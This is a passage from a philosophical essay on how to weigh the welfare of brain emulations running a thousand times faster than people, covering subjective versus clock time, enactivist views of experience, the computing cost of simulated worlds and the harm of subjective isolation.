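Simone's recording includes every signal that ever reached her brain. When the simulation runs a thousand times faster, the sight of a falling cup also reaches her simulated visual cortex a thousand times faster. In this case, then, the mind and its world speed up together.

Her rerun doesn't quite give her a matched world, because nothing she does can change what she receives next. She gets recorded input, as in the replayed afternoon, but for her whole life. Engineers could fix this by replacing the recording with a simulated body and surroundings that respond to her. The rescaling result implies that she would still go through the same states at every speed, so Mogensen and his opponents could have the same argument about her.

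If engineers connect Simone's simulated brain, running at k = 1,000, to a camera in an ordinary room, it won't relive her life, because the camera's picture will change far too slowly. There are then no longer two identical experiences at different speeds to compare, so a dispute about how speed alone affects welfare can't arise.

We therefore have to settle two things about a fast mind in an ordinary room:

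welfare per clock hour = number of hours that count × average welfare in each

Mogensen and his opponents disagree about how many hours to count in a faster mind's life. Enactivists question the average welfare per hour, which could be low or zero if experience needs a world that responds at the mind's pace.

### One clock hour, counted four ways

The table shows how many hours of an ordinary person's quiet contentment would be worth as much as one clock hour of an emulation's life at k = 1,000. The same numbers show how many hours of an ordinary person's pain would be as bad as one clock hour of the emulation's pain.

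| View | Mismatched world | Matched world |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time counts, and experience doesn't need coupling | 1,000, if the hours are as pleasant as ours | 1,000 |
| Subjective time counts, and experience needs coupling | About 1, or 0 if so slow an exchange doesn't count at all | 1,000, if a simulated world counts |
| Only living bodies have experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Only clock time counts | 1 | 1 |

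The figure of about 1 comes from the radical enactivist reading, in which experience runs at the pace of the interaction. The last row assumes that an emulation can have experiences without coupling. The zeros in the row about living bodies apply to emulations, not to a living person with a faster brain.

Pairing a fast mind with a fast world changes the value of a clock hour only for people who think both that subjective time counts and that experience needs coupling. But only some experience may need coupling, as evidence from dreams suggests. At a large speedup, even a small share that doesn't need it would outweigh the rest. Suppose that perceiving and acting provide nine-tenths of the value of an ordinary hour, and thoughts and memories that need no world provide one-tenth (the fractions are invented). If the mind runs a thousand times faster and the world doesn't, only the thoughts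 and memories speed up, so a clock hour is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101 ordinary hours.

A mind's welfare can also depend on the world even when its experience does not. Many philosophers think a good life includes having what you want, or having friends, and not just pleasant feelings. If an emulation wants its sister to recover from an illness, thinking faster does not make her recover sooner. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might come down to loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of dealings with each other. An emulation's history with an ordinary friend grows at the friend's pace, so at a thousandfold speedup, a thousand subjective hours of thinking about her add only one hour to it. Shulman and Bostrom think virtual reality could easily supply close equivalents of love, friendship and achievement, but a fast mind would need the people in it to be fast too.

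### Paying for the world

Shulman and Bostrom's claim is about welfare per unit of resources, and a matched world uses resources too. A faster emulation needs proportionally more computing power, though roughly the same amount of memory, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains. Suppose that a machine has just enough computing power to run a mind by itself at k = 1,000, and that simulating the body and surroundings at any given speed takes c times as much computing as the mind does. The machine now has to do 1 + c times as much work for each subjective second, so the mind can run only at

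k = 1,000 / (1 + c)

| c | Speed-up factor with a matched world |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 625 |
| 4 | 200 |

The middle row roughly matches the least detailed brain model in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. For the more detailed models, simulating the world adds almost no compute. A value of 4 would require a mind that takes very little compute or a very detailed simulated world.

At c = 4, the highest value considered here, giving the mind a world would reduce its subjective hours from 1,000 to 200. Someone who thinks experience needs coupling should still gladly accept this, since 200 hours are much better than one. For someone who thinks it doesn't, the world is optional, and the 200 hours would have to be five times as good to make up for the lost 800.

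Companions are a different kind of expense, because they have lives of their own. If two emulations share the machine and a single virtual world with c = 0.25, each runs at 1,000 / 2.25, or about k = 444. Together they live 889 subjective hours in each clock hour, more than the 800 that one would live alone. (This assumes that the world costs no more with two people in it, which is too generous, since each needs a body and a view of the room.)

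The computing power that runs one emulation at k = 1,000 could instead run a thousand at k = 1, though they would need about a thousand times as much memory. Either way, the emulations would have a thousand hours of subjective experience per clock hour. Someone who counts only clock time would credit the fast emulation with just one of those hours, and so should prefer the thousand slower ones if the lives are good. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to care about speed in particular, which is that some people think what matters is improving the lives of those who already exist, not creating more people. An existing emulation can gain from running faster, but it gains nothing from the creation of a thousand others. Shulman and Bostrom also expect the cost of speed to rise more steeply near the limits of the technology.

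### Waiting as a harm

The figure of 1,000 hours in the first row of the table holds only if those hours are as pleasant as ours, and in a mismatched world they might be awful. Suppose an emulation at k = 1,000 has an hour-long phone call with an ordinary friend who speaks 150 words a minute. The friend's 9,000 words would reach the emulation over 42 subjective days, at about 215 words a day. United Nations rules on the treatment of prisoners prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days, and an emulation at this speed would pass that limit in under 22 minutes of our time.

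In *Enhanced punishment*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, Roache described how someone might do this deliberately. If a prison uploaded a convict's mind and ran it a million times faster, the convict could serve a thousand-year sentence in less than nine hours, which would cost taxpayers far less than keeping a body alive for a thousand years. Roache later made clear that she wasn't recommending it.

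Even someone who counts only clock time may have reason to care about 22 minutes of loneliness. Long isolation can damage people, and an emulation that had been through subjective years of it would still be damaged after its engineers slowed it back to k = 1. Its misery might also deepen as the subjective weeks went by. Mogensen's argument holds the intensity of a pain fixed, so he could count both the lasting damage and the deepening misery as real harms.

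A fast mind needn't be idle, though. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an emulation that watches a coffee mug fall while it finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. The emulation seems quite content, but the newspaper's pages must turn at its speed, so a small part of its world is already matched to it. A library that ran at the same speed would need very little computing and might do a lot to prevent boredom.

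Engineers could also remove the boredom. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution gave us boredom and tolerance, which wear down our pleasures as we repeat them, and that the designers of digital minds could weaken both. They warn that radical changes to human psychology risk destroying what makes someone the same person, so this is easier with a newly designed mind than with a copy of a person. Removing boredom would solve only part of the problem. If experience needs coupling, an emulation that never got bored of a frozen room would still have very little experience.

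### Acting without knowing which view is right

The computing costs give a simple rule for choosing between the two worlds. Let p be the probability that subjective time counts and experience doesn't need coupling, and let q be the probability that subjective time counts and experience does need it. Ignore the entries of 0 and 1 in the table, which hardly affect the totals. With the whole machine to itself, the mind can expect 1,000p good hours per clock hour. With a matched world, it can expect 1,000(p + q)/(1 + c). The matched world is the better choice if

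q / p > c

For example, if p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the mind is better off with the world at c = 0.25, where it gets 400 expected hours instead of 300. At c = 4 it gets only 100, so it is better off without the world. This assumes that mismatched hours would be as pleasant as matched ones. If they would be miserable, the matched world is better at any value of c.

It is harder to decide how much a fast mind matters compared with an ordinary person. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen puts the probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally important way at 10 to 30%, while the researcher Jason Schukraft puts it at 70%. Mogensen also concludes that we should give much less weight to the welfare of fast digital minds. Suppose we take his lower figure, with a 10% chance that subjective time counts and a 90% chance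 that clock time does. At k = 1,000, the emulation's clock hour is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101 ordinary hours, so even a strong sceptic seems to give the fast mind about a hundred times the weight of an ordinary person.

But that result depends on holding the value of the ordinary hour fixed. If we hold the value of the emulation's hour fixed instead, an ordinary hour is worth a thousandth as much on one view and the same on the other. The average is 0.9, which makes the two hours nearly equal. Both calculations are valid. We know what an ordinary hour is like, which is some reason to use it as the unit, but a multiplier that changes a hundredfold with the choice of unit doesn't deserve much trust.

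Some decisions don't need a multiplier. For example, when an emulation has to talk with ordinary people, its engineers can slow it to k = 1 for the conversation. The emulation loses some subjective time, but it no longer has to wait, and its coupling with the world runs at the ordinary pace. A Gizmodo article that quotes Sandberg raises the question of whether emulations should have a right to live in real time. For an emulation with human friends, that right might matter more than a right to run fast.

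The choice between helping the AI and helping the human in pain also gets easier. If the AI is a program that its engineers can pause safely, they can stop it at once, help the human, and then find the cause of the AI's pain before restarting it. A paused mind doesn't suffer, whichever row of the table applies. The pause has a drawback if the AI lives in a matched world with others, because at k = 1,000 an hour's absence would be six weeks to its friends.
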